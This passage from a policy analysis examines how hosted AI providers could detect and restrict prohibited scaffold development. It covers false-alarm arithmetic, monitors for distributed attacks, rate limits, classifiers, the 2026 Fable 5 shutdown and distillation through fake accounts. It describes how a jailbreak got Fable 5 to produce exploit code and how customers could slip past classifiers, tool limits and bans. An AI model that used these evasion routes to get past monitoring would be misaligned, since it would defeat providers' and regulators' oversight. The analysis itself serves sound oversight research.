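Looking for several signs at once would rule out most of these cases. The shop might repeat its tests, but it would have no reason to train models, and the publisher would not ask Claude to redesign its scaffold. A company that builds agents for machine-learning engineers would still show all five signs. Its work might be legal under the draft agreement if the agents were for a particular application such as medical imaging.

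Better logs would still not show everything a scaffold can do, because a scaffold developed on one kind of task can help with another. In *MemoHarness*, a scaffold developed on programming problems also improved results on a multilingual test of general knowledge. An analyst could read every request, judge correctly that a customer was building a coding assistant, and still be wrong about what the scaffold could do.

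The direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run it on a standard set of tasks and compare its results with a basic scaffold's. This requires the customer's code, which the provider usually doesn't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* advises developers and the businesses that deploy agents to be ready to give investigators fuller logs after a serious incident. The regime could require the same of customers whose activity looked suspicious, and the provider's log would then serve as grounds for an inspection.

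Alternatively, the regime could prohibit something easier to see, such as running an unregistered automated search for better scaffolds on a hosted model. An analyst would then only have to recognise the search by its repeated tasks and changing instructions, and check whether the customer had registered it. This would be much easier than estimating how capable the resulting scaffold is. However, ordinary developers would have to register routine testing, and the logs would still not show searches run on local models.

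### Ten thousand false alarms

When prohibited projects are rare, most of the accounts that even a good detector flags will be innocent. Suppose providers serve 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to prohibited projects, one account per project. A detector that flags 90% of those 100 accounts and only 0.1% of the others would flag 90 prohibited projects and about 10,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

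In general, if b is the share of accounts that are prohibited projects, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake, then the chance that a flag is correct is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is 0.00001, so the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, even when that rate is small. Catching all 100 projects instead of 90 would barely change that share. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 111,000 innocent accounts.

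Grouping related accounts and sessions combines weak signs that mean little separately, and it gives the analyst fewer cases to judge, each with a longer history. If grouping turned the 10 million accounts into 4 million customers, and the longer histories reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.02%, the detector would flag about 800 innocent customers instead of 10,000.

Human reviewers can remove more of the false flags. The table shows the effect of each step, assuming reviewers clear 95% of the false flags and uphold 90% of the true ones.

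| Method | Prohibited projects flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account at a time | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Grouped | 90 | 800 | 10% |
| One account at a time, then reviewed | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Grouped, then reviewed | 81 | 40 | 67% |

The last line looks manageable for an enforcement body, although 19 projects have escaped. It holds only if grouping works and reviewers can tell the cases apart.

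Some evidence suggests that grouping works, but all of it comes from research on misuse. *Magnet* (2026) found that detectors which look at one session at a time fail when a user spreads a harmful goal over many sessions. It proposes tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, regardless of the user's apparent intent. This is close to what the regime would need, since a scaffold also grows in steps that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that tracking queries across independent conversations helped but still often missed misuse split into small parts.

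*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that groups activity from different accounts as it happens. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is, compares its content with earlier traffic, and places it in a cluster of similar requests. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the relevant parts belong to one operation. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

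The test used cyber tasks hidden in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the operations and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations. A conventional monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 75.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the conventional one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

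Grouping improved detection, but not enough to bring the monitor near the invented figures. The example has 100,000 accounts for each prohibited project, a thousand times the dilution of the harder test, and assumes a false-alarm rate about a fifteenth of the monitor's 1.47%. If 10 million harmless accounts each held one conversation, the monitor's rate would mean 147,000 false alarms. Brown and colleagues also had an easier problem, because their monitor looked for attempts to break into computer systems, which are simpler to define than an improvement in a scaffold.

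Grouping can also introduce errors. One account in Anthropic's September report was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who treated it as one project would have combined their work and inferred a project that none of them was pursuing. An analyst can also make the opposite error and fail to link accounts that one customer has opened under false names. Avoiding that error depends on identity checks as much as on logs.

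The assumption about reviewers is more doubtful. Reviewers can look for a victim in a fraud or hacking case, but for a suspected scaffold they have only the ambiguous requests that set off the detector, unless the customer supplies the code or explains the project. If reviewers could clear only half of the false flags, 400 innocent customers would still be flagged alongside the 81 real projects in the last line of the table. Careful investigation is also slow. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, and no team could give that much attention to each of 10,000 flags.

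A provider could skip the review and close every flagged account. Ten thousand closures would be few by current standards, since Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. In the same period, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those figures do not give the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appealed and many bans were unrelated to what a customer was building. Under the regime, though, the accounts closed by mistake would include those of many companies with advanced agents, whose ordinary work looks most like the prohibited kind.

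Information from outside the logs can improve these odds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources, alongside its own detection tools, among the ways it finds misuse. In one case from September, a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group led the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. If a similar tip narrowed the regime's search to accounts of which one in a thousand was a prohibited project, a detector with the same error rates would be correct in about 47% of the cases it flagged, instead of 0.9%.

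## Rate limits, blocked functions and withdrawing a model

Premise 3 is that the provider can restrict the activity it sees. Providers already restrict their customers every day, mostly to share out scarce computing capacity or to prevent misuse. The mildest measures slow every customer slightly, and the strongest switches a model off worldwide. In June 2026 the American government pushed a provider into using the strongest measure, so there is now a public record of how it works.

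### The arithmetic of a rate limit

Suppose a provider lets each account use Q tokens a day, and one run of a scaffold on one task takes T tokens. A project with A accounts can then make

A × Q / T

runs a day. With a quota of 10 million tokens and 2 million tokens per run, one account gets 5 runs a day, and 1,000 accounts get 5,000.

How much a rate limit matters depends on how the customer develops the scaffold. An automated search that tests 60 scaffolds (about as many as a typical Meta-Harness search tests) on 50 tasks each needs 3,000 runs. An engineer who tests a single design on the same tasks needs only 50 runs.

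| Accounts | Runs a day | Testing one design | Searching through 60 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 days | 600 days |
| 10 | 50 | 1 day | 60 days |
| 100 | 500 | Less than a day | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | Less than a day | Less than a day |

On a single account, the cap makes the search impractical but delays the engineer by only ten days, and it does not slow her thinking. She may not wait that long, since five tasks could be enough to show a large improvement.

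A volume cap is more effective against scaffolds that get their gains from extra computation. If a scaffold used 80 times the 2 million tokens in this example, roughly the multiple for LATS, one run would use up 16 days of quota. A cap on computation per task would target such scaffolds more directly.

Customers can also reduce T, the number of tokens per run, by shortening the history that the scaffold resends or by giving easy steps to a local model. Halving T doubles the number of runs possible under a cap. If customers test their scaffolds on an open-weight model, as in some of the Meta-Harness experiments, a cap on the hosted model slows only the agent that writes the scaffolds.

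Honest customers would be the first to reach a low cap. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that a person might send a chatbot dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Citing The Information, it adds that ServiceNow and Uber were among the companies that had spent their AI token budgets for the year by mid-May. A bank that needed 10,000 runs to convert its old programs to a new language would take five and a half years on one account with the quota above. The bank would have to ask for a higher limit under its own name, whereas someone hiding a project could open more accounts. The provider could make exceptions for customers like the bank, but it would then need a way to decide who deserves one.

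Customers can pay to exceed many existing limits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company brought its model Claude Fable 5 back to subscribers in July 2026, they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they had to buy credits. A well-funded project would pay, so to restrict scaffolds the regime would need a ceiling that customers cannot pay to exceed.

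### Classifiers that refuse or reroute

A rate limit applies equally to requests for a recipe and requests for help with a cyberattack. To be more selective, providers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look harmful.

The classifiers on Fable 5 screen for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and ambiguous requests, such as one to search for flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but carry a small risk. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes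 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Rerouting a suspected scaffold to a weaker model might suit the regime better than refusing its requests. An honest customer would not lose a night's work over a false alarm, and a prohibited project would still lose some of its capability. But the classifier would need some sign that a project is prohibited. A request for a chain of exploits is suspicious by itself, but a request to improve an agent's memory is ordinary engineering. Most work on agents would fall into the ambiguous group or the safety margin, and a classifier as cautious as Fable 5's would block a large part of it.

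False alarms also disrupt agents more than people, because an agent makes so many requests. Suppose a run consists of 200 requests and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless runs will be blocked at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred, the share rises to about 87%.

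Users can sometimes get past a classifier with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks unlock only requests in the safety margin or sometimes the ambiguous group, narrow harmful ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made immune to all jailbreaks. At the end of June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Someone building a prohibited scaffold might not need a jailbreak, however, because each request could be worded like an ordinary programming question.

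### Limits on tools and parallel sessions

A provider can switch off tools that run on its own servers, such as web search or a workspace where the model runs code. It has far less control over tools on the customer's machine. Even if it rejected requests that contain a list of tools, or accepted only tools it had approved, the customer could describe other tools in prose and have the scaffold extract the commands from the model's answers, because a model calls a tool by writing text. The agent might make more mistakes this way, but it would still work. Limits on tools are therefore strongest for agents that run wholly on the provider's servers.

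A cap on parallel sessions slows scaffold development. The account in the invented log from the previous section ran 24 sessions at once and revised its scaffold every 40 minutes. With a cap of four sessions, each round of tests would take three or four hours, so an eight-hour night would allow about two revisions instead of twelve. The total cost of the search would not change, and a customer willing to wait would reach the same result in a week. The provider can't always tell which requests belong to one session, so it would have to count simultaneous requests instead, and a busy customer-service agent may send hundreds at once.

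### Which software may connect

Providers' terms also restrict which scaffolds customers may use with a model. In 2026 providers enforced such terms for commercial reasons that had little to do with safety.

Customers pay for Claude mainly through a fixed-price subscription, which comes with a login and a usage allowance, or through an API key, which belongs to a developer's account and is billed by usage. Some subscribers had connected outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to their subscriptions. In an email that a customer copied into the forum thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic announced that from 4 April 2026 the allowance would no longer cover such programs, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could keep using them if they paid extra. Anthropic cited limited capacity, saying the tools "put an outsized strain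 on our systems".

This rule had ended by 15 June. Outside programs were again drawing on the subscription allowance, and Anthropic had paused a further change to how it would charge for them, according to its help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Since October, the larger plans have also included monthly credits for use through an API key.

The terms for developers are stricter. On its *Legal and compliance* page, Anthropic tells anyone who builds a product on Claude to use an API key. Developers may not offer a Claude login inside their own product or send their users' requests through subscription accounts. Businesses that preinstall Claude Code may not modify it. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice.

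Google was harsher with its own customers, suspending accounts that had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding product. A reply in *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quoted terms that forbid using outside software to access the service and list using OpenClaw with Antigravity as an example. Google later relented, and a reply in another thread, *I think I was using it to call up the ai model*, announced an automated unban for every account recently suspended over third-party tools.

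These episodes show that a provider can act against a particular kind of scaffold and can reverse its decision within weeks. But the terms govern how a scaffold connects and who pays for it. They don't limit how capable it is, and a developer with an API key can still connect a scaffold of her own design. The regime could go further and require providers to serve only registered scaffolds. But a provider could not inspect the code on the customer's machine, so an unregistered scaffold could pass as a registered one by sending the same opening instructions. The rule on API keys would help the regime more, because it makes developers run their scaffolds through accounts with billing details.

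### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the letter required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, even the company's foreign employees had to lose access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities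 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The programmer Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering shortly before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 the script got an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 instead. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter.

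The government was worried about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after the company refused. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's reaction, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

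Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

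Anthropic's later tests supported the first objection. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the ability that had caused the alarm was still available in other models after the order removed this one.

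On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiations, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Constantin (2026) describes as small in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

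Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. For this technique, the classifier may therefore have had more effect on which model answers than on what a user can learn.

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, which the industry had no common scale to measure. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The regime would need a similar scale for scaffolds before it withdrew a model because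 of one. The first criterion would also suit scaffolds, because there is little reason to act against a scaffold that does no more than a public one.

### Is hosted access an export?

The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has, in law, exported it to the foreigner's own country. The government can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it a letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs.

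Weights fit these rules well because they are technology that someone can hand over. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees at Anthropic and not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. To cover users, the government had to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as an export too.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. And the letter cited a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

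One of the two main arguments on the government's side is that access can lead to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code, the version that people write, from the object code that a computer runs. But export law excludes object code from the rule on deemed exports, so the possibility of reconstruction does not seem to be enough to count as a transfer.

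Rozenshtein raises the other argument, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument avoids the question of whether the user ever receives the model. However, it fits the actual order poorly, because the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case more generally, saying that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that they exist for technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model.

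In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing rules did not clearly cover such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

An international agreement could avoid this dispute if its members passed laws that explicitly cover hosted use. Such laws would probably be necessary because the customer of a hosted model never receives the model itself. This is the main safety advantage of hosting, but it also makes laws about transferring technology awkward to apply.

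### Withdrawing a model to stop a scaffold

The shutdown is good evidence for part of premise 3. A provider withdrew a model worldwide within hours and later restored it, first to a few organisations and then to everyone. Neither would have been possible with published weights. Being able to restore a model also makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because the only losses from a mistaken withdrawal are weeks of use and some trust.

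The shutdown was also indiscriminate. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, as did the security partners Anthropic had already chosen as trustworthy. The order depended on the nationality of each person using an account, so knowing which organisation held it was not enough. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that foreign employees and contractors might reach the models indirectly, through sales software or automated agents that call the API. To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to identify people several steps removed from the account it was billing.

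Withdrawing a model also leaves every scaffold intact on its owner's machine. On the evening of 12 June, many customers could have continued by changing the model name in their settings, as the error message suggested. Their scaffolds would have been less capable, but perhaps not by much on tasks the next-best model could also do. Because scaffolds can transfer between models, the regime might have to withdraw several models from several providers to stop one project, and every other customer would lose them too.

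Closing the project's own accounts would be far more proportionate. Anthropic's millions of bans show that providers can do this on a large scale, but it works only while the people behind the project cannot return under other names.

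## Customer vetting and evasion through many accounts

Bans work only if premise 4 holds, and tying calls to a real customer takes more than a login and a working bank card. According to Anthropic, AI companies in China used tens of thousands of false accounts in 2026 to copy the abilities of its models, which severely tested the premise.

### What a provider can check

Customer vetting can be as light as charging a card or as heavy as choosing each customer by hand.

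| Check | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Somebody can pay | Whether the card belongs to the customer, since thieves sell card numbers |
| Identity document | A real person opened the account | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Company ownership | Which people own and control the business | Who stands behind a front company |
| Stated purpose | What the customer admits to building | Whether the answer is true, and what the customer builds next year |
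| Selection for a trusted-user programme | The provider knows the organisation and has a reason to serve it | What each employee or contractor does with the access |

The first three checks help a provider keep a banned customer out. The stated purpose gives an analyst something to compare with the usage log. A company that registered a customer-service agent but tests training algorithms at night would have to explain the mismatch, even if neither activity looked suspicious alone.

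Providers tend to start with light checks and ask for more when something looks wrong. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government identity document to use some of its most advanced models through the API.

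Trusted-user programmes instead check customers before giving them access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing software, and it later restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy either model, although seven Chinese labs had attacked the models it sold to the public. No other form of vetting has such a good record, but this was an easy test because an outsider has very little traffic to hide in when the customers are few and known.

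Programmes that accept applications have fared worse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), fraudsters most often set up their accounts through the company's programmes for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. A provider that picks its partners can start with organisations it already knows, while one that offers easier terms to anyone claiming to be a student or a founder has to check the claims of thousands of strangers. The regime's permitted models would have hundreds of millions of users, so most of their customers would be strangers to the provider.

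### Banks have a duty to know their customers

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades under "know your customer" rules. An American bank must collect and verify a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. When the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify the person who controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. The bank also asks what the account is for so that it can notice payments that don't match that purpose, and it must report suspicious activity to the government. A bank that neglects these duties risks heavy fines.

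AI companies have no equivalent set of duties in the United States. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, subjects that concern how a developer manages its models more than whom it serves. Sanctions law forbids American companies to deal with certain people and countries, which gives providers a reason to check their customers but largely leaves the method to them. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill on the copying of American models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would produce federal guidance, which is usually not binding, and bring industry together on cyber defence.

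The regime could require providers to vet their customers, as banks must. The main benefit would be that the duty applied to every provider, because a company that vets strictly on its own loses customers to laxer rivals. Some false customers would probably still get through, since criminals still launder money through front companies and people who lend out their accounts. Banks can also often freeze or reverse a suspicious payment, but a provider that identifies a false customer a month late cannot take back the model's answers.

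### The account holder and the user

A provider can check an account holder thoroughly and still not know who uses the model. Resellers buy hosted access and pass it on, so the provider's records show the reseller as the customer.

Many intermediaries are respectable businesses. Developers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, where the cloud company opens the account and sends the bill. Routing services, also called aggregators, give a developer one account for models from many providers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, warns that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Honest users may welcome the privacy, but the provider may not know whether a connection serves one developer or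 thousands.

Other resellers exist because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on a profile by the researcher Zilan Qian to describe the grey market that serves users in China. Some businesses supply accounts in bulk, and others supply phone numbers or payment services. "Transfer stations" relay the requests and disguise their origin. The buyers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and they can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price.

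The sellers can afford these discounts partly because they collect free trial credit by registering accounts in bulk and split one subscription among several people. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some cheat customers by charging for a frontier model and serving a cheaper one.

Identity checks raise the sellers' costs but don't stop them. Intermediaries forge documents, and Uren writes that when forgeries fail, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the check in person. The provider then has on file the name and face of a real person who will never use the account.

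Sometimes users do not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was silently forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as Kimi's. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance data about a single person into what appeared to be Kimi. Anthropic would have refused this customer, but the request reached Claude through a false account that somebody else had opened.

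Checks on company ownership can fail too. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran its own relay service through a shell company with no obvious links to it, so a provider that checked only the registration papers would have taken the company for an ordinary reseller. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had set it up to collect conversations for training.

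Vetting does not help when someone steals an approved customer's credentials. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters collective, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment for it, took an API key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The log would have shown a legitimate business as the customer throughout. A provider can detect this only if the account's behaviour changes or its owner complains about the bill.

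### The copying campaigns of 2026

The Chinese labs used these channels mainly for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, saying that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single relay network had run more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

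The White House took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, told federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Alibaba's largest reported campaign was just starting then, and Uren dates it from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic told American senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

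By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Most campaigns spread their exchanges thinly across accounts, as dividing the published totals by the number of accounts shows.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | False accounts | Average per account per day |
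|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, in the June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

The averages are rough because several of the published figures are minimums, but none would look unusual for a software developer, whose coding agent can make thousands of requests a day. The February average was about 670 exchanges per account over the entire length of the campaigns. A provider that judged each account separately, and only by volume, would have failed to flag nearly all of the accounts.

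Bans slowed Alibaba only briefly because it had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic closed the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the competing labs apparently used the same relay networks.

Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. If both were complete, there were at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before that. Either Alibaba more than tripled its activity after the period described in the letter, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. Either explanation weakens premise 4, because by June Anthropic knew which company it was looking for.

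### Disputed claims and a doubtful list

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in portraying Chinese competitors as copyists. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked for comment in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September. His objection concerns Anthropic's motive and the legitimacy of distillation, not whether the accounts were false.

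Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of it in 2026. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI name six Chinese companies and say they targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. The agencies also believe the Chinese government probably knew about this.

Some details in the advisory cannot be right, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list, and they may have relied partly on the companies' own records. The advisory is still reasonable evidence that labs used several American providers at once, but it is weak evidence for any particular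 date or model.

LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a trade-secret theft claim over the copying is very unlikely to succeed under current American law, and warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. It takes the false identities more seriously, because getting around access limits by deception could support a computer-fraud claim. The regime could draw on that distinction, since a law against registering for hosted access under a false name would be much easier to apply than a law against learning too much from a model's answers.

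### How investigators connected the accounts

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. In February it said it had linked each campaign to a lab through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It also said other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts followed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Investigators used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff.

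The content of the requests also helped. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send this, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. MiniMax also reacted as a model developer would. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

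By September the company had changed its aim from banning relay accounts one at a time to acting against the whole operation, so it first tried to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation. This is close to what premise 4 requires, and it worked even though the accounts were not in anyone's real name. But the evidence came from millions of exchanges that had already taken place.

Providers can find such links sooner if they share signals. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI urged model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity, because the labs deliberately spread their work among several of them and switched automatically when one route closed. The agencies also told providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and subscriptions whose usage resembles a large company's. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White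 House has promised to tell American companies about attempts it learns of and to help them coordinate.

If the regime had a single body to compare providers' records, that body could also issue each verified developer one ID number to use with every provider. A project split among three providers would then appear in the combined records as one customer, unless the developer had borrowed someone else's number.

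### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) has since reported early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise statement that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

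Reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer, are valuable to a rival because they show how to reach the answer. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic tested their value by training models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. Hiding the full text therefore lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points, but a rival could still train a capable coding model from the summaries.

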